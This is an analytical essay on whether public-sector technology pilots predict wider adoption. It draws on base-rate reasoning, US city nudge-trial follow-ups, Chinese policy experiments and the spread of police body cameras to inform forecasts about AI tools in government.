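# How well early public-sector pilots predict the later spread of AI tools

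## The heuristic and how to test it

Public bodies such as police forces, courts, welfare offices and city governments often pilot a new technology, using it on a small scale for a limited time to help them decide whether to use it widely. Pilots usually become public knowledge years before anyone can count adopters, so people who forecast technology rely on them. Their heuristic is to expect a tool to spread to similar public bodies once one is piloting it. Governments have tried many AI tools since 2023, and someone who trusts the heuristic would use a list of today's trials to predict which tools will spread through public administration. Police body cameras, facial recognition, court risk scores and online government services are old enough to show how often such predictions are right.

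American police leaders gave a clear example of the heuristic. More than 100 chiefs and other specialists met in Washington in April 2011 to discuss technology, and the Police Executive Research Forum, a professional body for police chiefs, published *How Are Innovations in Technology Transforming Policing?* (2012) from that meeting the following January. In the introduction, the forum's executive director, Chuck Wexler, wrote that he expected police work to enter a new technological age within one or two decades, "as the technologies that we currently are testing really take hold". He allowed for setbacks, for instance from the Supreme Court, which was then weighing whether police could attach GPS trackers to suspects' cars. But he expected the setbacks to "be far outnumbered by the advances", a claim about proportions that can be checked.

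Such enthusiasm was common at the time and sometimes self-interested, though that does not make Wexler's forecast wrong. The charitable foundation of Motorola Solutions, which sells radios to police, supported the publication. In 2011, *Time* magazine named the predictive policing programme in Santa Cruz, California, one of the best inventions of the year (Joh 2025).

### Two claims that sound alike

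A forecaster looking at a pilot needs to know whether most piloted tools go on to spread. People easily infer that they do from a different claim, that most tools that spread through government were piloted first. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't help the forecaster.

To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose vendors offer public bodies 500 tools over some period, and public bodies pilot 100 of them once each. Ten years later, 25 of the 500 have spread, meaning that at least half of the bodies that could use each tool do.

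| | Spread | Did not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Never piloted | 5 | 395 | 400 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

In the "Spread" column, 20 of the 25 successful tools had a pilot, so the probability of a pilot given spread, P(pilot | spread), is 80 percent. In the "Piloted" row, 20 of the 100 piloted tools spread, so P(spread | pilot) is 20 percent. Both fractions have the same numerator, the 20 tools that were piloted and spread, but different denominators. A historian who interviewed the makers of the 25 successful tools would hear about pilots from most of them, even though a forecaster who predicted that all 100 piloted tools would spread would be wrong about 80.

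In the invented table, a pilot is good evidence that a tool will spread. Only 5 of the 400 unpiloted tools spread, or 1.25 percent, compared with 20 percent of piloted tools, so a piloted tool is 16 times as likely to spread. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, is 5 percent for all 500 tools, and news of a pilot should raise a forecaster's estimate from 5 to 20 percent. The heuristic is still false, because "expect the tool to spread" means at least that spread is more likely than not.

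Hardly anyone keeps a list of the tools that no government tried, so most of the available evidence covers only the "Piloted" row of the table.

### How to measure spread

Diffusion is the spread of a tool across the organisations that could use it. Counts of adopters measure only the breadth of adoption, which is the share of eligible organisations that have the tool. Depth of use is how much of an adopter's relevant work the tool does. Breadth and depth can differ greatly. For example, Wexler noted that 71 percent of the agencies in a 2011 survey had licence plate readers, but typically on only a few vehicles.

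Lag is the number of years between the first documented pilot and a stated level of adoption, such as half of eligible bodies. Abandonment is the end of a pilot or deployment without a replacement of the same kind, so a police force's swap of one vendor's cameras for another's does not count. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, made much the same distinction between people who drop an idea for a better one and people who drop it because they are dissatisfied with it.

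Breadth usually follows an S-curve over time: slow at first, then fast, then flat near a ceiling. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a particular S-curve, the logistic, to the share of corn acreage that farmers in 31 US states planted with hybrid seed:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed of growth, and a fixes where the curve sits on the calendar. Dividing both sides by K − P and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

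ln[P / (K − P)] = a + bt

The left-hand side is the log-odds of adoption, measured against the ceiling, and it rises by b every year. Iowa went from 6 percent hybrid seed in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. With a ceiling of 100 percent, its log-odds rose from about −2.75 to about 2.20, or roughly 1 a year. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that a region with a slope of 1 goes from 12 to 88 percent in four years, while a region with a slope of 0.5 takes eight.

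The ceiling, K, is the difficult term for a forecaster. Griliches estimated it by eye, trying different ceilings until the plotted points fell on a straight line, which he could do because he had most of the curve. Someone watching a few pilots has only the bottom of it, and fast growth there is very weak evidence of where growth will stop. For example, two tools might both start at 1 percent adoption and grow with a slope of 1, one with a ceiling of 100 percent and the other with a ceiling of 20 percent. They would stand at 2.7 and 2.5 percent after one year, and at 6.9 and 5.6 percent after two, a difference that a patchy survey would miss. After six years they would stand at 80 and 19 percent.

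The formula also can't represent abandonment, because the curve can only rise when b is positive. Griliches treated it as a summary device, and he later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with a model in which time is essentially an outside force. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson 1991) compared a fixed logistic like this one with a version that let the ceiling move and let farmers give up the technology. The flexible version fitted the spread of American semi-dwarf wheat better. A model of AI tools, which a court or a city council can ban, surely needs the same flexibility.

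### Why a trial might lead to adoption

Rogers's theory of how people adopt innovations supports the heuristic. Rogers divided the process into five stages: people learn of an innovation, form an attitude to it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and then look for confirmation that they chose well. Trying the innovation is part of the decision stage, and most people will not adopt it without a trial, because a small trial reduces their uncertainty about the consequences. Rogers added that most people who try an innovation go on to adopt it if it has some advantage over what they already do.

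The theory supports the heuristic only for tools that work better than existing practice, since a pilot that reveals no advantage ought to end in rejection. Pilots are usually run to find out whether a tool does work better. The evidence that trying before buying speeds adoption is also weaker than its fame suggests. In a field experiment among Iowa farmers, free trials of a weed spray shortened the time to a decision by about a year. But Rogers proposed the general rule that innovations spread faster when people can try them on a limited basis "in spite of the lack of strong evidence".

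One part of the theory does explain how a single pilot could lead a whole sector to adopt a tool, because another person's trial can partly replace one's own. Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn before 1939 planted it on only 15 percent of their corn acreage in their first year. Later adopters, who had watched their neighbours, planted it on 60 percent if they started in 1939 or 1940 and 90 percent if they started in 1941 or 1942. Similarly, a police force that has watched a neighbouring force test cameras for a year might buy them without running its own test.

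But farmers decide for themselves, whereas in organisations such as public bodies, as Rogers pointed out, the people who choose a tool are often not the people who have to use it, and adoption generally slows as more people take part in the decision. *Fitting Health Financing Reforms to Context* applies his theory to a public-sector case in Uganda, where schemes that paid for health care by results were slow to reach national scale between 2003 and 2015. An earlier review of research on service innovations, reproduced in *RAMESES publication standards* as a model of good reporting, concluded that an innovation's attributes "predict (but do not guarantee)" its adoption. It also found almost no studies of whether complex service innovations last.

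### Three traps in the records

Failed pilots leave few records. Rogers complained that in his own field, a successful innovation leaves adopters whom researchers can question, while an unsuccessful one leaves little that is easy to study, and the agencies that fund much of the research work to promote innovations. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we can see are not typical of all cases. Of the 100 invented pilots, 20 spread and 80 did not. If 60 of the 80 failures left nothing a researcher could find, the visible record would hold 40 pilots, half of which spread, and a true rate of 20 percent would appear to be 50 percent.

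Rogers told a story in which his own judgment looks wrong. In 1954 he interviewed an Iowa farmer who refused to use agricultural chemicals because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers scored him as a laggard. US regulators later banned several such chemicals, including a cattle-feed additive that Rogers had counted among the innovations in his study.

Pilot sites can mislead too, because organisers tend to choose favourable ones. Presumably a manager who wants a trial to succeed looks for willing staff and good data. The closest well-measured parallel is hybrid corn, though there companies chose the areas, not officials. Griliches showed that seed producers followed expected profit and entered the "good" corn areas before the "poor" ones. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 percent of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but in the western parts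 of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas they had levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent. A forecast based on Iowa would have been far too high for those areas. Early adopters also seem to keep innovations more often than late ones. In a study of Ohio farmers that Rogers cites, 14 percent of the earliest adopters gave up innovations they had taken on, compared with 40 percent of the last. So even an accurate count of the pilot sites that kept a tool may overstate its prospects elsewhere.

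The word "adopted" is also unclear, since it may mean one licence that nobody uses. Rogers warned that earlier researchers had often recorded a stated intention to adopt as adoption, and so may have counted changes that never happened. Use can also stop almost at once. *Using diffusion of innovation theory to understand the factors impacting patient acceptance* followed an online appointment service at a primary care clinic, where 45 percent of registered users stopped after a trial use. Some of them may not have needed a doctor again, and the study covered patients rather than organisations. Still, a count of registrations would not have shown the drop.

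### Evidence for and against

All three traps make the heuristic look better than it is. Counting too soon can make it look worse, because a tool that a city first piloted in 2024 may still be spreading slowly when it is counted as a failure. A fair test therefore needs a list of pilots drawn up as they begin, and it must define in advance which bodies are eligible, what level of adoption counts as spread, and when the deadline falls. Rogers similarly recommended that researchers follow innovations while they are still spreading and study failures alongside successes. Wexler's "10 to 20 years" suggests a deadline, and the 10-year mark passed in 2022.

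On those terms, the heuristic holds if more than half of the listed tools reach, say, half of the eligible bodies within ten years. If fewer than half do, it fails, even if every success began with a pilot. Under a weaker version, a pilot only raises the odds that a tool will spread. That version can hold even if few tools spread, as long as comparable tools without pilots did worse, and it fails if they did just as well. A tool that reaches most bodies but does little of their work is evidence for a forecast of wide adoption and against a forecast of heavy use.

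Both versions of the heuristic are claims about rates, so one famous success or failure cannot settle either. Testing them would take a complete list of trials, including failures. Such lists are rare, and the best of them record only the first step, whether the body that ran the trial kept the tool. That step still matters a good deal, because a tool that its own testers drop is unlikely to spread to others.

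## How often US cities kept what their own trials tested

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) has the most complete list of this kind. It follows up 73 trials of letters, emails and text messages to the public that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities adopted the new version after 20 of the trials, or 27 percent. None of the trials involved AI, but the list includes those that did not lead to adoption.

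### How the trials worked

The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British "nudge unit" that uses psychology to make small, cheap changes to how governments deal with the public. In one trial, a city that wanted more people to pay overdue traffic fines randomly sent some of them its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared the shares who paid within three months. Other trials tested messages that prompted police applicants to turn up for an exam or asked business owners to register online. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15.1 percent.

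DellaVigna and colleagues started from the office's records of 93 trials. They dropped 23 that were hard to compare, such as those without a clear control group or with partners other than US cities, and added three more that the same cities had run. From March 2021 they contacted every department involved, and after a year and about four exchanges per department they had an answer for all 73 trials. The 73 exclude 27 trials that the office began but abandoned after logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. If no city adopted anything from those, the adoption rate for all trials that started is 20 in 100.

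A change counted as adopted if the department used at least one of the new versions in its communications after the trial. If a version had several new features, the department had to keep at least half of them. Versions that a city had used after the trial but no longer sent in 2021 or 2022, for instance because of the pandemic, still counted. The 27 percent therefore includes changes that did not last. Treating the trials as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 39 percent.

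### Good results made little difference

Cities adopted the messages that worked in their trials only slightly more often than those that did not, though a city might sensibly drop a message that failed. Only 33 of the 73 trials produced a statistically significant improvement, meaning one that chance would rarely produce. The table gives the observed adoption rates beside forecasts from a survey of 118 people, a comparison from a policy brief with the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

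| | Trials | Adopted | Observed rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 73 | 20 | 27% | 32% |
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive, not significant | 24 | 6 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and significant | 33 | 10 | 30% | 47% |
| Change to an existing message | 21 | 14 | 67% | 41% |
| New message | 52 | 6 | 12% | 30% |

Cities were much more likely to adopt what they tested if they already sent the message before the trial. For these existing messages, the result also mattered. Cities adopted 9 of the 10 changes that brought a significant improvement, and 5 of the other 11. Of the messages set up for the trial, they adopted only 1 of the 23 that brought a significant improvement, and 5 of the other 29. Two of the new messages that cities dropped had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

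Rogers's rule that people who try a better innovation usually adopt it fits the existing messages well but fails almost completely for the new ones. This is despite the cities having better evidence of an advantage than an Iowa farmer could get from a test plot.

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated how much weight officials gave to the results. In their model, an official starts with a belief about how much better the new version is, with variance σ₀² around it, and then sees a trial result with sampling variance σₛ². A rational official gives the result the weight

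w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²)

and gives the earlier belief the rest. The adoption data imply a σ₀ of 0.23 percentage points. For the median trial, σₛ² was 0.35, so w = 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.35), or about 0.13. An official who expected no gain and then saw a gain of 4 points would revise the estimate to only about half a point. Even that may be generous, since a version of the model in which officials ignored the results altogether fitted the data better.

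Whether the message already existed mattered more than the cities' characteristics. Adoption was 32 percent in larger cities and 22 percent in smaller ones. It was 33 percent where someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19 percent where all of those staff had left. With so few trials, neither difference was statistically significant.

### Inertia or cost

Budgets do not seem to explain the gap between existing and new messages. An existing letter already has a place in the budget and a new one does not, but the gap was nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send. Better management in departments with existing messages does not seem to explain it either. The gap was as large between trials within the same city, and departments in the sample put forms online and updated them about as often as the same departments in similar cities.

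DellaVigna and colleagues therefore favour organisational inertia as the explanation. They split the effort of adoption into C₁, sending any message at all, and C₂, choosing its content. A department that already sends a yearly letter has the staff and routine in place, so C₁ is close to zero and only the wording has to change. For a message created only for the trial, C₁ is high, and the message stops unless someone acts to continue it. The records fit this account, since cities that did not adopt a new message sent nothing afterwards rather than a rival version.

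Inertia and cost are less distinct than they sound, since C₁ represents staff time and attention. Comparing paper with email rules out printing and postage as explanations, but not labour. City officials seem to think attention is scarcer than staff time. DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed staff about 25 trials that had gone well without leading to adoption, and also surveyed 45 officials from other cities. Both groups rated priority from decision-makers as the most useful help, above funding and extra staff, and reminders and stronger evidence as the least useful. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, the economist Jason Collins suggests, in what he admits is a cynical reading, that running trials is fashionable and the work of scaling them up is not.

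Assuming the effects lasted, adopting every version with a positive effect would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points across the trials. The versions cities did adopt would improve them by 0.89 points, about a third as much.

### What the experts expected

Before the results were public, DellaVigna and colleagues posted a ten-minute survey, *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities* (2022), on a website that collects forecasts of research findings. The 118 respondents included 67 researchers, 19 people from nudge units and 14 government workers. After learning that 78 percent of the trials had at least one version with a positive effect and 45 percent had one with a significant effect, they estimated how many of the trials had led to adoption.

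The experts' average forecast was 32 percent, about 5 points too high, a gap that could be due to chance. Nudge-unit staff forecast 37 percent, about 10 points too high. The experts were therefore only mildly optimistic, and their average forecast was well below what the rate would have to be for the heuristic to work.

The respondents were much worse at predicting which changes would last. They overestimated adoption after a significant success by 17 points and adoption of new messages by 18, but underestimated adoption of changes to existing messages by 26. They expected adoption to be 11 points higher for existing messages than for new ones, when the actual gap was 55. Government workers came closest, but they expected a gap of only 22. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the good overall forecast is little evidence that the respondents understood the process.

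### Policy trials in China

The city study covers only whether cities kept what they had tested themselves. The largest body of evidence on how local trials spread to general use comes from China, where ministries test policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The experiments lasted 2.25 years on average, and 53.9 percent became national policy. Carbon emissions trading, for instance, began in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and went national in 2021. A reform of county finances reached 1,246 counties in more than ten waves but ended in 2015 without a national rollout.

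The Chinese rate is twice the American one, but the two are hard to compare. Wang and Yang could see only experiments that the central government had formally endorsed, so local trials that never won its support are missing. Some of the experiments were also hardly tests. In 30.7 percent of them, the government had published a timetable for national rollout before the trial began, and 62.0 percent of those went national. Of the rest, only 36.2 percent did. That lower figure is the better match for a true pilot, because the decision was still open. (The two rates average out at about 44 percent, not 53.9. The likeliest reason is that they count about 104 unfinished experiments as not having gone national.)

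The trial sites were richer, on average, than the places left out in 80.7 percent of the experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in about half of all experiments. Officials' ambition and patronage explain nearly half of this bias toward richer places. Prefectures whose leaders had better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and a province received 28.8 percent more of a ministry's experiments after someone who had worked in that province became the minister.

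Local governments also spent about 5 percent more in the relevant policy area during trials, and did not repeat this extra effort when the policy went national. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites. Ministries did not fully correct for such distortions when deciding which policies to expand. If a trial county's land revenue doubled because of a windfall unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The version that Wang and Yang (2025) published in the *Journal of Political Economy* also includes the three main findings, on site selection, extra effort and the government's incomplete correction for both.

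The Chinese rate may also be out of date. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a turn to central control after 2013 that left less room for local adaptation.

### Letters, policies and AI tools

Letters are in some ways easier to adopt than AI tools. The cities' lawyers and communications staff had approved the messages before each trial, and the staff who would have to adopt a change had helped to design it. A new paragraph also needs no procurement contract, security review or training, whereas AI tools often need all of these, and some also meet public opposition. DellaVigna and colleagues expect higher political barriers and larger costs in other settings. These differences suggest that the 27 percent adoption rate is too high an estimate for AI tools.

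But two differences suggest that AI tools may be adopted more often after a pilot than the cities' nudges were. The Behavioural Insights Team had nothing to sell after a trial, while a software company has a sales team and a reason to seek a renewal. A letter also stays the same after its trial, while AI tools have improved quickly, so an office that rejected one in 2024 may have good reason to try its successor in 2026. The city study found something similar on a small scale, with cities reporting in 22 percent of trials that the work had led them to use nudges in other messages or run their own trials, whether or not they had kept the version they first tested.

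I think the comparison with AI pilots depends most on what happens when a pilot ends and nobody acts. A trial letter stops, but software on a self-renewing subscription continues by default, as the cities' yearly mailings did. DellaVigna and colleagues make a related point about companies whose testing software adopts the winning version automatically, which removes the barrier to adoption. An AI pilot on free licences with a fixed end date resembles the trials of new messages, of which cities kept 12 percent. An AI feature inside a case-management system that staff already use is more like the trials of existing messages, of which they kept 67 percent. The range between these rates is a better guide to AI pilots than the average, though neither rate comes from software.

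The Chinese experiments are less like trials of AI tools. Many were changes to taxes, licences or insurance, and the ones that spread did so because the central government ordered it. A national health service or tax authority can likewise order its offices to use a tool. American police forces and courts mostly decide for themselves, so after a successful trial in one place, officials elsewhere still have to be persuaded.

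An experiment in Brazil comes closer to that kind of spread. Researchers invited a random group of mayors to a session on the evidence for letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and later asked which municipalities were sending them. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimate that the session persuaded about 42 percent of the attending cities that already sent a letter to adopt the recommended wording, but only about 3 percent of the others to make a change such as starting to send one. The 42 percent estimate has a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a model that gives existing letters no special role fits the data about as well.

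## Police body cameras: from trials to near saturation

Thousands of separate American police departments have adopted body-worn cameras, which officers attach to their clothing to record their dealings with the public. Few agencies had them in 2012, when police in Rialto, a Californian city of 100,000 people, began a year-long experiment. By 2025, nine in ten of the agencies that answered a national survey had them. Cameras are the strongest case for the heuristic, because anyone who saw the Rialto trial and expected them to spread was right. It is less clear that the trials caused the spread.

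### Plymouth and Rialto

Police in Plymouth, in south-west England, ran a small test of head-mounted cameras in 2005. Press coverage drew interest from abroad, and other British police units soon started small tests, according to Goodall (2007), in *Guidance for the Police Use of Body-Worn Video Devices*. In October 2006 Plymouth began a bigger trial, in which 300 trained staff shared 50 cameras. It lasted six months and cost £375,000, according to the local force, Devon & Cornwall Constabulary (2007). In July 2007 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, offered £3 million to equip forces across the country. The official evaluation credited the cameras with more convictions, earlier guilty pleas and less paperwork, The Register (2007) reported. But it compared incidents recorded on camera with incidents that were not, and these may have differed in other ways.

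Even the enthusiasts expected cameras to stay scarce. In guidance that the Home Office issued in the same month as the funding, Goodall warned forces not to let people expect every officer to have one.

Rialto probably ran the first randomised trial of how cameras affect the behaviour of police and the public, according to the systematic review *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*. The city had only 54 frontline officers, and comparing two groups of 27 would have detected only a large effect. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) therefore randomised shifts instead, as they report in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*. Each week for a year, they randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras, for a total of 489 shifts with cameras and 499 without.

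Officers recorded 8 uses of force on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without, so force was about twice as common without cameras. But with only 25 incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Complaints from the public fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. That drop is weak evidence for the cameras, because 2 of the 3 complaints came from shifts with cameras.

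Ariel and colleagues suspected that officers who had got used to the cameras also behaved better on shifts without them. That would explain why force and complaints fell across the whole department, but other changes in Rialto that year could too. Taser, which sells police equipment, provided the cameras, and Farrar worked for the Rialto police, so both had an interest in the results.

### Adoption since 2014

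No single survey covers American agencies over the whole period. The best figures come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018) covers all general police agencies, and *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) covers the sheriffs' offices that police many counties. *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing* (Nix, Todak and Tregle, 2020) gathers earlier estimates and reports a 2018 survey of 665 municipal police chiefs. The latest figure comes from *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Michigan State University survey of police departments and sheriffs' offices in 2025. A company that distributes federal camera grants commissioned that survey.

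| Year | Agencies counted | Share with cameras | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Police agencies | 25–33% | Nix and colleagues |
| 2016 | All general police agencies, including sheriffs | 47% | Hyland |
| 2018 | Municipal police departments | About 50% | Nix and colleagues |
| 2020 | Local police departments | 62% | Henry and colleagues |
| 2020 | Sheriffs' offices | 65% | Brooks |
| 2025 | Police departments and sheriffs' offices that replied | 91.6% | Henry and colleagues |

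Half of American police agencies had body cameras by about 2017 or 2018, five or six years after Rialto began its trial and twelve or thirteen years after the first tests in Plymouth. Cameras therefore easily pass a test of reaching half the eligible bodies within ten years if the count starts with Rialto, but narrowly fail if it starts with Plymouth, since the share was still 47 percent in 2016.

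The 2016 figure also includes agencies that reported they were still piloting cameras. They made up about 19 percent of all agencies with cameras, and 42 percent of local police departments with cameras and at least 500 officers. By 2025 only 2 of the 640 agencies with cameras were still piloting them, and all 27 responding agencies that served 250,000 people or more had a camera programme. Although 27 is a small number and nobody followed the 2016 pilots individually, it seems that nearly all the big departments piloting cameras in 2016 went on to adopt them, a far higher adoption rate than that of the new messages in the city nudge trials.

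Agencies with cameras also equipped a larger share of their officers over time. In 2016, these agencies had 29 cameras in service for every 100 full-time officers. In 2025, about 90 percent of agencies with cameras said they had issued them to all officers or to all staff.

### Projecting the curve to 2025

The logistic formula that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn can turn two surveys into a forecast. Brooks reported that 39 percent of sheriffs' offices used cameras in 2016 and 65 percent in 2020. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the log-odds of adoption were:

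2016: ln(0.39 / 0.61) ≈ −0.447

2020: ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.619

They rose by 1.066 in four years, so b ≈ 0.267 a year, about a quarter of the speed of hybrid corn in Iowa. Five more years at that speed give:

2025: 0.619 + 5 × 0.267 ≈ 1.95

P = 1 / (1 + e^−1.95) ≈ 0.88

The forecast for 2025 is therefore 88 percent, close to the 91.6 percent found in that year's survey. However, the forecast depends heavily on its inputs. In a separate 2016 survey, Hyland put sheriffs' offices at 46.4 percent instead of 39, partly because that survey counted any office that had acquired cameras, even for testing. Starting from 46.4 percent lowers the forecast to 83 percent. The choice of ceiling affects the forecast even more. A curve with a ceiling of 80 percent fits 39 and 65 percent just as exactly but gives 77 percent for 2025, and two points are not enough to determine which ceiling is right.

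The survey also covered police departments, which greatly outnumber sheriffs' offices, and Henry and colleagues did not publish a separate figure for sheriffs. Adoption among local police departments rose from 48 percent in 2016 to 62 percent in 2020, and the same method projects 77 percent for 2025. Weighting the two forecasts by the number of agencies of each kind gives about 79 percent overall, some 12 points below the survey's figure.

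Some of that gap arises because large agencies, which are more likely to have cameras, were overrepresented among those that replied. Henry and colleagues wrote to 2,500 agencies, and 699 (28 percent) replied. About a fifth of those had ten officers or fewer, whereas nearly half of all agencies in the 2016 count had fewer than ten full-time officers. Reweighting the 2025 results to the 2016 size mix lowers the share with cameras from 91.6 to about 89 percent.

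Reweighting cannot correct for differences between agencies of the same size. An agency without cameras has less reason to fill in a questionnaire about them, and Henry and colleagues warned that this may have inflated their result. The survey's 89 percent is a ratio of about eight agencies with cameras to one without. If agencies with cameras were twice as likely to reply, the true ratio would be about four to one, or 80 percent. So a moderate difference in willingness to reply would close the gap between the survey and the forecast for all agencies. The true figure for 2025 is probably between 80 and 90 percent, which is near saturation at either end, but the survey is not accurate enough to confirm the 88 percent forecast for sheriffs.

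Camera adoption was also less steady than the smooth curve suggests. When Henry and colleagues asked agencies what year they had adopted cameras, the answers clustered in 2015–16 and again in 2020–22.

### What drove the spread

The first of those bursts came after a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, and the second after police killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020. Both deaths led to public demands that police be more open about their use of force. *PROTOCOL*, the plan for the systematic review (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2019), attributes the rapid adoption of cameras to publicised events like these, together with companies that already had products to sell. By 2015 the two largest makers reported sales to 41 percent of US departments.

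Cameras also had unusually broad support. Police leaders, civil rights groups, police unions and the public often disagree about reform, but Nix and colleagues point out that each had a reason to want cameras. Activists hoped to expose misconduct, and officers hoped to disprove false complaints. But Boston's police union went to court to stop a camera requirement, and an earlier study that Nix and colleagues cite found that departments with collective bargaining were less likely to use cameras.

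Federal money helped police agencies buy body cameras. The Justice Department awarded more than $23 million for cameras in 2015 and had awarded nearly $70 million in 339 grants by early 2019. But about 60 percent of the agencies with cameras in 2025 had bought them without any grant, so federal money cannot explain most of the adoption. It probably mattered most to small agencies, 850 of which received $23.7 million through a separate federal programme.

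Respondents to the 2025 survey named 20 states that require cameras. South Carolina passed such a law in 2015, after a bystander filmed an officer shooting Walter Scott in the back as he ran away, but its mandate applied only to agencies that could find outside funding. Even so, mandates make the later growth poor evidence that agencies were copying successful trials, because agencies may have bought cameras to comply with state law rather than because they had seen them work elsewhere.

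### The Washington trial

A much larger trial than Rialto's, run in Washington, DC, during 2015 and 2016, found no detectable effect on police behaviour. Its results came out in 2017. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports that 1,189 officers were randomly assigned to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Because the trial randomised officers, they did not switch between the two conditions from shift to shift, as officers in Rialto had. Officers largely complied, with those assigned cameras uploading about 665 videos a year each and the others about 14.

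The officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by an estimated 74 incidents a year per 1,000 officers. The standard error was 87, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. They also drew slightly more complaints. Both differences were well within what chance could produce. Yokum and colleagues found small, statistically insignificant effects in each of the city's seven police districts.

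Several things could have hidden a real effect. Officers without cameras often answered calls alongside officers who had them, and may have behaved better as a result. But use of force and complaints did not change in either group after the cameras arrived, which counts against this explanation. Bystanders with phones might already have been deterring misconduct, but Yokum and colleagues found that cameras made no more difference at night, when fewer people film. Washington might also be unusual. In a December 2017 interview about the new studies, Kaste (2017), a reporter for the American radio network NPR, mentioned a smaller trial in Las Vegas that found fewer complaints, but thought the best summary was that cameras had no clear effect.

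Adoption kept rising anyway, partly because most large departments had already decided to use cameras. A 2015 survey of large agencies found that 95 percent either had them or intended to get them. Washington was already rolling them out when its trial began, and the researchers randomised which officers got them first, so the trial came too late to change the decision. The systematic review counted at least 30 studies of cameras' effects within six or seven years, but few existed when departments began rushing to adopt cameras.

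Departments also wanted cameras for purposes that the Washington trial barely tested. In 2016, about 80 percent of agencies with cameras said they had bought them to improve officer safety, gather better evidence or reduce complaints. Only 34 percent named reducing the use of force. In 2025, 98 percent agreed that cameras protect officers from unwarranted complaints, and 67 percent that they help to expose misconduct that might otherwise go unnoticed. These are agencies' opinions of their own purchases, but they show why agencies keep using cameras. A chief who bought cameras to settle disputes about what happened has little reason to drop them just because the average rate of force stayed the same.

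Reputation probably also mattered. Nix and colleagues draw on the theory that public bodies adopt what the public, politicians and courts expect of them, whether or not it improves their work. After Ferguson, a department without cameras looked as if it had something to hide. Trial results seem to have had little influence, as with the cities' nudges, though here that helped adoption.

### Storage costs and abandonment

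The agencies that dropped cameras mostly did so because of the cost of storing video. *Some police departments dump bodycam programs amid high costs* (Kindy, 2019) described several cases. East Dundee, a village near Chicago with 17 officers, cancelled its order before recording anything because a new chief could not justify $20,000 a year, though he said cameras "are wonderful for winning public trust". Police in Wahoo, Nebraska, ended their programme when a new state law required them to keep video for at least 90 days, which raised the yearly cost to $15,000 for five officers. Arlington County, Virginia, decided against cameras after a pilot put their cost at $300,000 a year.

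Clarksville, Indiana, is the clearest example of a rule change that ended a working programme. The town had used cameras since 2012, keeping videos for 30 days and spending between $5,000 and $10,000 a year on storage and maintenance. A 2016 state law required towns to keep videos for at least 190 days. According to Law Officer's *police begin shelving body cameras citing increased data costs*, the chief expected these costs to rise to between $50,000 and $100,000, and he withdrew the cameras. A trial in 2012 could not have revealed that increase, because the law did not exist yet. Laws of this kind were meant to make cameras more useful for accountability, but they led some towns to stop using them.

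Nobody knows how many agencies have done the same. Kindy found no government body or industry group that counted them, and Henry and colleagues did not report how many of the 59 agencies without cameras in their survey had once had them. Even if all 59 had tried cameras and given them up, that would be 8.4 percent of the agencies that replied, though agencies that gave up cameras may have been especially unlikely to reply. More than half of the 59 were considering getting cameras within two years, and only 7 had ruled them out for that period.

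In 2016, during this wave of cancellations, Chuck Wexler, the police research director who had forecast in 2012 that the technologies then under test would take hold, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why two police departments stopped using body cameras*) more specifically that departments without cameras would be rare within a decade. He was right or very nearly right, but almost half of agencies already had cameras when he spoke, so his forecast was much easier to make than one based on a few pilots.

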